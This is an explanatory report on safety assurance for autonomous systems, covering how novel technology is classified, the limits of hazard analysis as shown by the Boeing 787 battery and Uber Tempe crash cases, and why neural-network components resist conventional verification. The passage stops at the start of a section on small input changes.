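# Novel technologies and unpredictability in the safety assurance of autonomous systems

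## What makes a technology novel, and what must safety assurance show about it?

Safety assurance is the activities and evidence that justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers developed it for railways, aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, where they could draw on a long record of earlier machines and their failures. A novel technology has little or no relevant service history and few or no established rules. The term also covers a known technology in a new use. Self-driving cars, pilotless aircraft and uncrewed ships all contain novel technologies, so their makers have to justify confidence without much of the usual record.

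A driverless taxi approaching a crossing in the rain collects raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Software turns the data into a description of the scene that includes the wet road, a parked van and a person on the kerb. A planning program predicts whether the person will step out and decides to slow down, and the brakes slow the taxi. Smith (2022), in *Up and down the Pyramid of Predictability*, calls these steps sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Understanding usually depends on a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. An error in understanding affects the later steps. If the software mistakes the person for a signpost, the taxi may fail to slow down even though its planning program and brakes are working correctly.

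*The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly) describes a hazard as a condition of the whole system that can lead to an accident in certain surroundings. The taxi holding its speed with a person in its path is a hazard, whereas a mislabelled image can only contribute to one. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A target failure rate puts a number on the risk that a regulator will accept. For large airliners, any failure condition that could destroy the aircraft should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

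Such a number means little without the conditions it applies to. For an autonomous vehicle, these conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD): the places, roads, weather and speeds it was designed for. Our taxi's ODD might be the mapped streets of one city, below 70 km/h, with no snow. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Once the system goes into service based on that argument, the public bears any remaining risk.

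### Novel compared with what?

Whether a technology counts as novel depends on how and where people have already used it. Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, includes "known products used in a new way" in its definition of new technology. DNV is a classification society, a body that writes technical rules for ships and offshore structures and certifies compliance with them. Its *Qualification of New Technology* (2011) also counts proven technology in a new environment as new, and possibly a system of proven parts combined in a novel way.

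Space engineers apply a similar test. *The Habitable Worlds Observatory Technology Development Plan* (2026), written for a planned space telescope, follows a NASA guide in which a technology is new if its application is novel or goes beyond what earlier work has demonstrated in performance, fit or form, or integration with other parts. The plan adds that the spectrum from new technology to heritage is continuous, and that classifying an item always takes some judgement.

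A new technology may lack applicable rules as well as service history. In *New Technology Qualification*, the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), another classification society, describes technologies with "no service history in the proposed application or environment", to which existing rules may not directly apply. The two gaps tend to occur together because engineering rules are largely based on experience from earlier service. DNV considers detailed rules for every kind of autonomous ship neither possible nor desirable at present, and plans to develop its guidance as it gains experience from projects.

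A technology with a good record in one place can still need new evidence when it is used in another, as an example from another industry, carbon capture, shows. Fortum Oslo Varme, which ran a waste-to-energy plant in Oslo, chose a Shell process that uses amine solvents to strip carbon dioxide from flue gas. The process already had a reference plant with the same chemistry, at Boundary Dam in Canada. But according to CCS Norway's *Developing Longship*, the Canadian flue gas was different and the emission limits there were less strict, so Fortum built a pilot plant and tested the solvent under its own conditions.

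### DNV's matrix

DNV's recommended practice DNV-RP-A203, which DNV (2019) reissued and later amended, turns this relative notion of novelty into a rating method. Engineers break a system into parts and rate each part on the technology's track record and on how well the application is known. The two ratings together give the part a class from 1 to 4.

| Application area | Proven technology | Limited field history | New or unproven technology |
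|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Limited knowledge | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| New | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Class 1 means no new technical uncertainties, class 2 new technical uncertainties, class 3 new technical challenges, and class 4 demanding new technical challenges. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Marine energy* (2020), which sets out a closely parallel scheme for wave and tidal machines, explains what the column headings require. Proven technology, which it calls "validated", has a documented record in a defined environment and failure modes that engineers have identified and control. Technology with limited field history has too thin a record to rule out new uncertainties. New or unproven technology has failure modes that are unknown or only partly understood.

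Only class 1 is exempt from qualification, DNV's process for gathering evidence that a technology will work within stated limits. CCS Norway also quotes DNV's condition that experience counts only if it is documented, traceable and accessible to the assessors, so a supplier's assurance that its product has "run for years" does not count.

Where would three familiar items fall? The placements here are judgements, and a reasonable engineer could move any of them by a cell.

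A car's lidar uses well-understood physics, and surveyors and robot builders have used lidars for decades. Engineers know the main causes of failure, such as dirt on the window, heavy rain or weak reflections from dark surfaces. Lidars have a shorter record in city traffic, concentrated in a few cities and climates. The car's lidar therefore falls into class 2, because the technology is proven but knowledge of the application is limited. A lidar design with only a short record would fall into class 3 in the same application.

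A neural network that detects pedestrians is harder to classify. In *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety*, written for a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2018) knew of no generally accepted list of typical errors even for modern neural networks alone. If the test is whether people know the network's failure modes, that points to the right-hand column and class 4. Driverless taxis have since carried passengers, and an operator with a documented record could argue for limited field history and class 3, but a newcomer with a newly trained network could not.

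Radar on an uncrewed ship is in DNV's class 3, above the lidar, because its application is new. Ships have carried radar since the 1940s, and the set itself may be identical to one on a crewed ferry. ABS would rank it a little differently. *Technology Qualification on the Route to Autonomy* (2017), by an ABS manager in Marine Link, sets out four categories that require increasing effort. A familiar design in a new application (C2) needs less work than a new design in a familiar application (C3), whereas DNV puts both in class 3. DNV's ranking seems safer for the uncrewed ship because the change of use is large. On a crewed bridge, an officer who suspects that a patch of clutter on the display is a small wooden boat can look out of the window, but an uncrewed ship has no officer aboard to do this.

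The matrix could still mislead an assessor here. IEC defines the application area by environmental conditions, maintenance conditions and operating parameters, but leaves out who makes the decisions. An assessor checking those criteria might find the same sea, salt and range settings, and put the radar in class 1.

### Open streets and absent drivers

That possible mistake comes from treating novelty as the only source of unpredictability. An open environment and the transfer of decisions from people to machines can also make a system unpredictable. Each of the three can occur without the others, so they should be treated separately.

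A driverless metro on a fenced track takes over the driver's decisions, but in a setting its operator controls. University of York's *Closing the gaps* (2022) makes this point about rail and factories, and treats openness as a spectrum. An ordinary human-driven taxi uses no novel technology but works in an open environment, where the driver handles unexpected events. Fortum's solvent was new to its application, but it was used in a closed plant and took over no human decisions.

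The driverless taxi has all three. Smith argues that data-driven techniques and open environments compound the problems that begin with the transfer of decisions, and he gives the example of an infusion pump, a device that feeds drugs into a patient's bloodstream. Older pumps kept within preset limits, and a clinician judged whether a requested dose was dangerous. Newer ones are starting to make that judgement. Nobody has a full account of what the clinician's judgement involved, technically, legally or ethically, so developers use machine learning to find patterns in past doses. A hospital may then connect a patient to several pumps at once, with several clinicians giving treatment, a combination that does not appear in the data.

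Each source undermines the usual remedy for another. People normally handle an open environment by putting a person in charge, but transferring decisions to the machine removes that person. The machine would then need an exact specification of what it must do, which can't be complete for an open street because no one can list every situation that might arise there. Experience would remove the novelty in time, but rare situations arise slowly in an open environment, so even a long record can still lack them.

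Ships show the same combination. The European Maritime Safety Agency's *Framework for Generic Risk Assessment Tool for MASS Concepts* (2020), which DNV (then DNV GL) wrote about maritime autonomous surface ships, defines automation as a machine performing a function that a human previously carried out. It therefore breaks each voyage into functions and identifies whether a person or a machine performs, supervises or supports each one. An assessor who followed that procedure would notice that there was no officer at the radar.

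### Three ways of not knowing

"Uncertainty" covers several conditions that call for different responses.

Suppose one model of brake sensor fails on average once in a million hours. Nobody can predict which sensor will fail on a given day, but the fleet's owner can predict roughly how many will fail in a year and can fit a spare to each car. This is random variation. More data will improve the estimate of the failure rate but will not make individual failures more predictable.

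Suppose instead that the taxi's detector misses some fraction of wheelchair users at dusk, and nobody has measured that fraction. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and which more evidence could reduce. The developer can get that evidence by testing the detector at dusk.

Unknown unknowns are dangers that nobody has thought of, so no analysis includes them. They are also a lack of knowledge, but nobody can commission a test for a question nobody has thought to ask. Alexander and colleagues hold that safety arguments are inherently incomplete with respect to unknown unknowns, and list this among the problems that may have no solution. They also think such dangers are more likely with novel technology. They cite a 2017 report that researchers had tricked the visual recognition of autonomous cars by putting small stickers on road signs. No hazard log would have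 contained this danger before somebody thought of it. Once somebody had, it became an ordinary epistemic question of how often the trick works, with which signs, and from what distance.

Much of the change as a technology matures is of this kind. *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (2015) describes novelty as relative to a domain and fading with time, until people know more of the possible outcomes and can perhaps assign probabilities to them. While a technology is young, an engineer can add up the failure rates of all the taxi's parts and get a total well below the target failure rate, yet leave out the largest danger because nobody has identified it.

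### What assurance has to show, and the experience it assumes

Industries have their own software safety standards, such as DO-178C for aircraft and ISO 26262 for cars, which differ in terms and methods. Hawkins and colleagues drew from them the "4+1" principles, four principles and one that cuts across them, which they regard as constant across industries. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that the established processes still apply to autonomous systems but need supplementing, especially where machine learning does the perceiving and deciding. The gap is easier to see if we ask how an engineer would know that a system meets each principle. Hawkins and colleagues explicitly mention the need for past experience only under Principle 4, and elsewhere we have to infer it from their examples.

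**Principle 1: software safety requirements must address the software's contribution to system hazards.** Engineers must state that contribution as specific failure modes. One example is "key bounce", in which an infusion pump registers a single keystroke as several and delivers 100 mL an hour instead of the 10 the nurse intended. Engineers can now write a requirement against key bounce because it occurred in earlier pumps. The US Food and Drug Administration received over 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009, and designers can learn a great deal from them. The developer of the first pedestrian detector had no such reports to learn from.

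**Principle 2: the intent of the requirements must survive as engineers break them down into detail.** In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. A sound safety requirement kept the spoilers and thrust reversers from deploying in the air. The detailed design translated "on the ground" into sensor readings. The spoilers required more than 12 tons on each main landing gear, or wheels turning faster than 72 knots; the reversers required the weight condition. The aircraft touched down banked, with its weight on one side, and its wheel slid over the water without spinning up. Neither condition held, so the devices stayed shut, and two of the 70 people aboard died. The software had done what its specification required, but the thresholds reflected only the kinds of landing that the designers had in mind. "Give way to pedestrians" needs similar assumptions about what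 pedestrians look like and do. With a learned component, many of those assumptions are implicit in the training data, where engineers cannot read them off as a list of requirements.

**Principle 3 is that the software must satisfy its requirements.** Investigators of the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander concluded that a software error had probably shut down the descent engines too early. Tests had not adequately checked how the software handled brief false signals from the touchdown sensors. Testers cannot try everything, so they choose tests based largely on faults they have met or heard of. Hawkins and colleagues warn that it is hard to make either testing or analysis complete, particularly for software that implements autonomous capabilities.

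**Principle 4 requires engineers to identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software,** including behaviour not covered by any requirement. On a Boeing 777 flying out of Perth in 2005, the software had long excluded data from a faulty accelerometer. When the back-up also failed, the software started using the faulty one again, because a restart had erased its record of the fault. The pilot had to disconnect the autopilot and fly back by hand. Since nobody can trace every possible coding error to a hazard, development teams adopt accepted good practices. Hawkins and colleagues want the reason for each practice to rest on "some experience" of how the problem it addresses has led to safety incidents. Such a reason is hard to give for a technology that has had few incidents, or whose incidents remain in company files.

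**Principle 4+1 requires confidence in the other four principles to match the software's contribution to risk.** At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, a computerised system and a hard-wired one both protect the reactor. The assessors judged that the two systems fail independently enough to split the risk between them, so they could ask for less evidence about the computerised one. To make that judgement, they had to know how each system fails. A taxi developer who wants to split the risk between a camera network and a lidar network has to show that they will not both miss the same person, for example on a wet evening. This also requires knowing how each network fails, and people do not yet have that knowledge about a novel component.

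## Why do hazard analyses miss dangers in new technology?

Hazard analysis is a systematic search of a system's design for ways it could cause harm. Developers of a novel technology have few incident reports to check the results against, so they may have little besides the analysis to rely on. The common methods give analysts places to look and questions to ask, but the analysts must supply the answers.

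### How the methods search

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list a system's components, write down the ways each could fail, and trace the effects of each failure up through the system to the whole vehicle. They usually also estimate how likely and how severe each failure is, so that designers know where to add safeguards. One line for the driverless taxi might record that dirt on the lidar's window hides everything to the left of the car. An engineer can write that line because people already know that dirt blocks lidars. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) defines FMEA as covering "all known and reasonable failure modes", which leaves out any failure mode that nobody knows about.

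In fault tree analysis, analysts start with a single event they want to avoid, such as the taxi failing to brake for a pedestrian. They ask what could cause it directly, then what could cause each of those causes, until they reach events whose probability they can estimate. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient alone, and their probabilities roughly add up if they are rare. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent.

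Suppose each of the taxi's two brake circuits fails on one trip in 10,000. The tree then gives one trip in 100 million for both failing together. If contaminated brake fluid disables both circuits on one trip in a million, the real figure is about one in a million, a hundred times worse, and an analyst who never thought of the fluid would not notice the error. Something similar happened on a Boeing 747 near Bangkok in 2008. The designers had provided several generator control units so that one failure would not matter, but the units sat close together below a galley sink, which overflowed onto them.

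System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, starts from the observation that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, human and automatic, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it too early or too late, or continues it for too short or too long a time. Finally, they look for reasons the controller might do any of these things.

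An analysis of the taxi's brake command might find that the planning program could fail to brake when a person is in the way. The analysts would then ask why the program might treat the road as clear. One possible answer is that the detector mistook a wheelchair user at dusk for a street bin, but the analysts will think of this only if at least one of them knows or suspects that detectors make such mistakes.

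### Dangers outside anyone's experience

In *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, a retired aviation certification specialist and four NASA researchers argue that hazard analyses depend on what analysts already know (McCormick, Graydon and colleagues, 2023). Analysts using methods such as FMEA and STPA work through a design piece by piece, asking what-if questions, but the researchers argue that such questions cannot reveal an outcome nobody can conceive of. In their deliberately far-fetched example, analysts inspecting an aircraft compartment note that a fuel coupling might leak and that a nearby duct gets very hot. If the analysts had somehow never heard of fire, they could complete the analysis correctly and still miss the danger.

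Even experienced engineers working on mature machines can miss hazards. A Boeing 737 of the airline TACA lost thrust in both engines near New Orleans after flying into hail. Until then, engineers had not understood that hail behaves differently from water inside a turbofan engine, or that certification should consider the two separately. An analyst who had considered the effect of hail on the engine might well have relied on what was known about rain.

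In January 2008, a Boeing 777 came down short of the runway at Heathrow. The accident revealed a "sticky" range of temperatures in which water in aviation fuel causes serious problems. Engineers had known for decades that fuel contains water and that water freezes, but they hadn't known about this range. Similarly, few people appreciated the effect of volcanic ash on engines until all the engines of a Boeing 747 stopped near Jakarta in 1982.

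McCormick and colleagues describe many established safeguards as "cumulative scar tissue" from bad experiences. *Safety III* (2026), a paper on the systems-theory approach behind STPA, rejects the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's account of conventional safety work as mainly a reaction to accidents, and holds that every industry has put its main effort into preventing them. The two views are compatible because engineers do try to prevent accidents, but much of what they know about prevention comes from past accidents.

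McCormick and colleagues think that using software to search for hazards would run into the same limit. An automated tool examines a digital model, which represents only the properties its designers thought relevant, and it finds only the kinds of dangerous combinations its makers programmed or trained it to find. For example, an engine model that treats hail as water would give the wrong answer.

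Hiring exceptionally clever or experienced people may not stop hazard analyses from missing dangers in new technology. University courses mostly teach how systems behave when they work, and experienced engineers may bring lessons that don't apply to it. For example, engineers often make a bridge safer by adding material, but they often make software safer by removing code.

### The 787's lithium-ion battery

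Investigators of the Boeing 787's battery failure documented the safety analysis as thoroughly as the failure itself, though the battery had nothing to do with autonomy. In 2004, Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, that it intended to use lithium-ion batteries for the aircraft's main battery and for its auxiliary power unit, a small onboard engine. The FAA's existing rules did not adequately cover such batteries, so it added nine requirements, known as special conditions. Boeing contracted this part of the electrical system to Thales, which subcontracted the batteries to the Japanese manufacturer GS Yuasa.

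Boeing's analysts classed a battery fire as catastrophic, so it had to meet the one-in-a-billion limit for events that could destroy an airliner. They classed smoke without fire as hazardous, with a limit of one in 10 million flight hours. They identified overcharging as the only known cause of fire, and Boeing added protections against it. The analysts also knew that a short circuit inside a cell could make the cell vent hot gas and smoke, but they assumed the failure would not spread to the other seven cells.

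The evidence for this assumption was mainly one test. In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through a cell to cause a short circuit. The cell smoked, its neighbours warmed up, and none of them vented. NTSB found several faults with relying on this result:

- The test took place at a normal temperature for the equipment bay, about 10 to 15 °C, although the battery's rated maximum was 70 °C.
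- The battery was a preproduction model, and it was not electrically grounded as it would be in the aircraft.
- Nobody repeated the test to see whether the result varied.

After the incidents, investigators in the US ran a nail test at 70 °C, and the failure spread to every cell. Japanese investigators ran three tests. The failure spread in both tests with a grounded battery, one at 70 °C and one at 30 °C, but not in the test with an ungrounded battery at 30 °C.

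GS Yuasa had no service history for the new 787 battery cell, so it used data from about 14,000 of its industrial cells, which had a similar mechanical design and had never vented. From these data, Boeing predicted that a 787 battery would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. The NTSB found no documented comparison of how the two kinds of cell would be used or the environments they would operate in. Unlike an industrial cell on the ground, an aircraft battery goes through changes in altitude on every flight.

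On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston, and a mechanic found the auxiliary battery on fire. On 16 January, the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 vented in flight, and the pilots made an emergency landing at Takamatsu, Japan. The whole 787 fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours.

How unlikely was this if the prediction had been right? At one event in 10 million hours, the expected number in 52,000 hours is 0.0052. If events occur independently and at a constant rate, the number of events follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of two or more is

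1 − e^(−0.0052) × (1 + 0.0052) ≈ 0.0000135,

or about 1 in 74,000. If Boeing's figure applied to each battery rather than each aircraft, the two batteries double the exposure and the chance rises to about 1 in 19,000.

Even among 1,000 such predictions, all correct, the chance of at least one surprise this large would be only a little over 1%. It is therefore unlikely that people simply noticed the one prediction, among the many in an airliner's safety assessment, that went wrong by chance. The observed rate was one event per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the prediction, although two events give only a rough estimate. The events may have shared a cause, such as a manufacturing defect, which would make the 1% figure less applicable but would also mean that the prediction had left out something important.

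The investigation into the battery suggests that people had thought of the danger but ruled it out on weak evidence. In March 2006, the FAA wrote that lithium-ion batteries were much more prone than older types to self-sustaining overheating. In November 2006, a development battery burned during a charging test, probably after a short circuit inside a cell. Boeing had also recognised that one cell might set off others. McCormick and colleagues attribute the failure to a broader lack of expertise, arguing that the battery's designers and approvers would not have put the hazard into an aircraft if they had truly understood the inside of such cells.

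The reviews did not catch the mistake. One of the FAA's special conditions required a design that prevented uncontrolled heating, but no certification document linked this requirement to the assumption about neighbouring cells. The NTSB concluded that this omission probably contributed to the FAA's failure to see that it needed a test in which one cell overheated.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did from its own records. The software reported no sensor or system fault, and it first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the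 car was travelling at about 71 km/h.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
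| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software used an object's class and previous positions to predict where it would go. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the previous positions and was left with a single point, although the full series would have shown an object moving steadily across the road. When the class stayed the same long enough to build up a short history, the software assumed that a vehicle or a bicycle would follow its lane.

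The design also made no allowance for jaywalking. The software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to people who were away from a crossing. It could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified the woman as one.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop within the limits Uber had set on how hard the car could brake (7 m/s²) and how quickly the braking could build up. By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 42 metres to stop within both limits, a distance it would cover in a little over two seconds at full speed. This car had just over 20 metres left. A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact could have been early enough.

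Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its limits. It was designed to then alert the operator and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

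Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

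Uber knew that its test cars could encounter jaywalkers. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars drove themselves, and their training included motorised dummy pedestrians. The test fleet had already driven the route about 50,000 times. But the company had not built that knowledge into the software, and it relied on the operator to handle cases the software could not.

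The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. She had looked down towards where she had put it for about a third of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. The investigators judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. They also found that Uber had given her a task that people predictably do badly, watching a system that usually works. The company had cut the crew from two people to one in late 2017. It had cameras facing its operators, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash. Its self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk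 while impaired by drugs, and insufficient state oversight of testing.

### Hazards without a fault

An analysis limited to broken parts could have missed the dangers in Uber's software, because the software was designed to drop the tracking history and delay braking. The car standard ISO 26262 mainly covers malfunctions. ISO 21448, published in 2022 after a preliminary version in 2019, adds hazards from functional insufficiencies, where nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for a situation.

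Under ISO 21448, engineers first describe what the function should do and in which ODD, then work out what harm its behaviour could cause there. Next, they look for weaknesses in the specification and in the performance of sensors and algorithms, and for the triggering conditions that turn each weakness into hazardous behaviour. They also consider foreseeable misuse. If the risk is too high, they improve the design or narrow the ODD. They test known scenarios, gather evidence that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low, and keep monitoring the system after release.

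In the Tempe crash, the insufficiencies would include the discarded history and the lack of a crossing goal for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The triggering condition would be a person pushing a bicycle across the road there, and the foreseeable misuse would be an operator looking at her phone. A team that asked the standard's questions and listened to its own operators would have had a good chance of finding these problems without new science.

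The standard also sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them, and one of its aims is to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios they don't know about. This is an improvement on methods that stop when the analysts run out of ideas. But engineers have to look for these scenarios by driving and testing under varied conditions, and they cannot tell from the analysis how many remain.

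### Can a better method replace expertise?

Supporters of STPA reasonably argue that its questions suit autonomous systems better than a list of parts that could fail. In the Tempe case, an analyst drawing the control structure would have had to include the operator and the feedback she received. The drawing would have shown that the designers expected her to act within a second, without an alert. Asking when a brake command might come too late would have led the analyst to the one-second delay. However, these problems are easier to identify after reading the accident report.

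Direct comparisons are less favourable to STPA. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) applied both methods to the same forward collision avoidance system and found similar results. This was one case study, and the skill of the analysts affects any such comparison. A more basic problem is that researchers can count the hazards that only one method finds, but not those that both miss. These missed hazards matter most for a novel system, and they may become known only in service.

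The evidence for newer methods aimed at AI is weaker, since much of it consists of worked examples. These can show that a method finds hazards, but not that it finds more than a competent team would have found without it. Checklists probably have the clearest benefit. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, covers a very wide range of considerations, including insect remains on camera lenses, an example mentioned by McCormick and colleagues. A team that has never encountered this problem can still read the item and check its cameras. A method can therefore pass on expertise that a team lacks, provided that somebody else already has it.

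To learn how hail behaves inside a turbofan, the engine designers needed an experiment and a reason to run it. No method of analysis could have given them that knowledge. McCormick and colleagues seem right about such cases, but their argument is less convincing as a general explanation, because if every missed hazard counts as missing expertise, no accident could count against the claim. The battery and Uber cases are better explained by people not using knowledge they had, which a stricter procedure can help prevent. The paper itself recommends one, a project-wide log of engineers' assumptions and shortcuts, so that the team evaluates each of them later.

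A procedure can also include rules for handling gaps in engineers' knowledge. The draft FAA guidance that Boeing used called for extra conservatism in the analysis or design wherever critical data or assumptions could not be fully justified. According to the NTSB, Boeing should have followed this guidance by allowing for the possibility that one failing cell would set off the others. Boeing could have done so without understanding lithium-ion chemistry any better, as long as it recognized that a single nail test was not enough to rule out that possibility.

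Boeing took this approach when it redesigned the battery after the fleet was grounded. Engineers added insulation between the cells and changed the charging limits, but they also put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to the outside of the aircraft, in case a cell failed anyway. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) describes another battery event on 14 January 2014, when a technician in the cockpit of a 787 at Narita saw white smoke rising from under the fuselage, outside the aircraft, where the new duct was meant to send it.

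## Why is a learned component harder to predict than conventional software?

Nobody can work out what a neural network will do by reading its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many of the usual ways of checking software assume that someone can work out what the software will do by reading it. Uber's one-second braking delay was dangerous, but it was an ordinary rule written by engineers, and anyone who read it could have worked out what the car would do in an emergency.

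### A braking rule and a pedestrian detector

Suppose the driverless taxi must brake whenever a person is in its path and less than two seconds away at its present speed. An engineer can write this as one line:

`if person_in_path and distance < 2 * speed: brake()`

A reviewer can match each part of the requirement to a part of the line of code, and can also find faults in the requirement itself without running the program. At 20 metres per second, the taxi starts braking 40 metres from the person. It needs about 29 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s², but 50 metres on a slippery road that allows only 4 m/s², so the reviewer can predict a collision there.

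Engineers also measure code coverage, the share of a program that their tests have run. As *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains, full statement coverage means that the tests run every statement at least once. The aircraft software standard DO-178C also uses a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Its central idea, according to *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), is that tests must show that each condition can change the outcome independently, which takes only three tests for the braking rule.

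| Person in path? | Less than two seconds away? | Brake? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |

If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the taxi would have braked in all three tests and the testers would have caught the mistake. Coverage can also reveal code that no requirement calls for, because tests based on the requirements never run it.

The rule relies on a detector to determine whether a person is in the path. Fraunhofer IKS's *Uncertainty in ML safety assurance* (2023) gives an example requirement that such a detector correctly detect each pedestrian within a critical range. Engineers can't define "pedestrian" in code, so they collect labelled images and adjust the network's weights until its outputs mostly match the labels.

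To make a system traceable, a designer normally derives detailed requirements from general ones and justifies each step. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that with a learned component "those links are broken", because the detailed requirements are the trained network itself. The network may contain millions of weights, and a reviewer has no requirement to check any individual weight against.

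Code coverage, the share of a program's code that tests execute, is almost meaningless for a neural network because the program multiplies and adds numbers in much the same way for every image. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) cites a case in which one randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage. Full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is no more useful. According to *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018), it is trivial to achieve for networks built with the mathematical function tanh and intractable for those built with ReLU, another common function. Researchers have proposed measuring coverage of a network's individual neurons instead, but engineers usually can't tell what a neuron represents, so they don't know what covering it shows.

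The comparison is somewhat unfair because the detector's task is much harder than the rule's, but the evidence is still missing. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports the conclusions of a seminar of safety and AI specialists. Engineers know what to test in hardware and ordinary software because these follow physical and logical laws. The specialists knew of no comparable theory for learned components.

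### What designers intend and what the data specify

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and Lawton, 2019) uses the term "semantic gap" for cases where engineers cannot completely specify what a system should do. With a learned component, the training data stand in for the missing specification. The network can then match the data in a way its designers did not intend.

For example, *Colosseum V2* (2026), a benchmark for robot controllers, tested how learned controllers respond to changes in their written instructions. Researchers paraphrased the instructions, removed them, or replaced them with random words or instructions for another task. None of these changes made much difference to a controller called ACT. Paraphrasing, for instance, lowered its success rate by an average of 0.28% with one arm and 0.57% with two.

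The researchers suspect the instructions had no effect on ACT's actions. Its designers wanted a robot that follows instructions, but the training examples probably allowed it to succeed from the camera images alone. A test with the original instructions would not have revealed this. A pedestrian detector could have a similar flaw if most people in its training images were standing at crossings, because its detections might then depend partly on the painted stripes.

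### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a component and those in which it operates. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 images taken on clear days, then tested them without further training on images of fog, rain, snow and night. The results below show how well YOLO11m, the detector with the best average score in clear weather, detected people.

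| Conditions | Labelled people it found | "Person" detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 55% | 75% |
| Snow | 47% | 81% |
| Fog | 45% | 72% |
| Rain | 42% | 72% |
| Night | 36% | 74% |

The detector found about a third fewer of the labelled people at night than on a clear day, but its detections were correct almost as often. A developer who checked only those detections would see little wrong. Mean average precision, the usual summary score, can also hide the missed people. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that this score combines results across many confidence thresholds, so it doesn't directly show how many objects a detector misses at the threshold a car uses.

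Many people in street images are small or partly hidden, so these figures do not give the chance that a car would miss somebody directly in front of it. The bad-weather images came from a different dataset, so other differences, such as the streets or cameras, may explain some of the drop. Mahin and colleagues trained each detector only once, and some results are based on few examples. YOLO11m's score for trucks fell by 91% at night, but the night images contained only 22 trucks.

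Developers can reduce the effect of a shift they know about. George, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, used an image generator to turn labelled daytime pictures into night-time ones. Training on the generated pictures cut one detector's average miss rate at night from 20% to 16%. Adding some real night-time pictures brought it to 14%, the same as training on the full set of real ones. But the team had to know it needed night-time pictures, so this remedy does not help with unknown unknowns.

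### Small changes to the input

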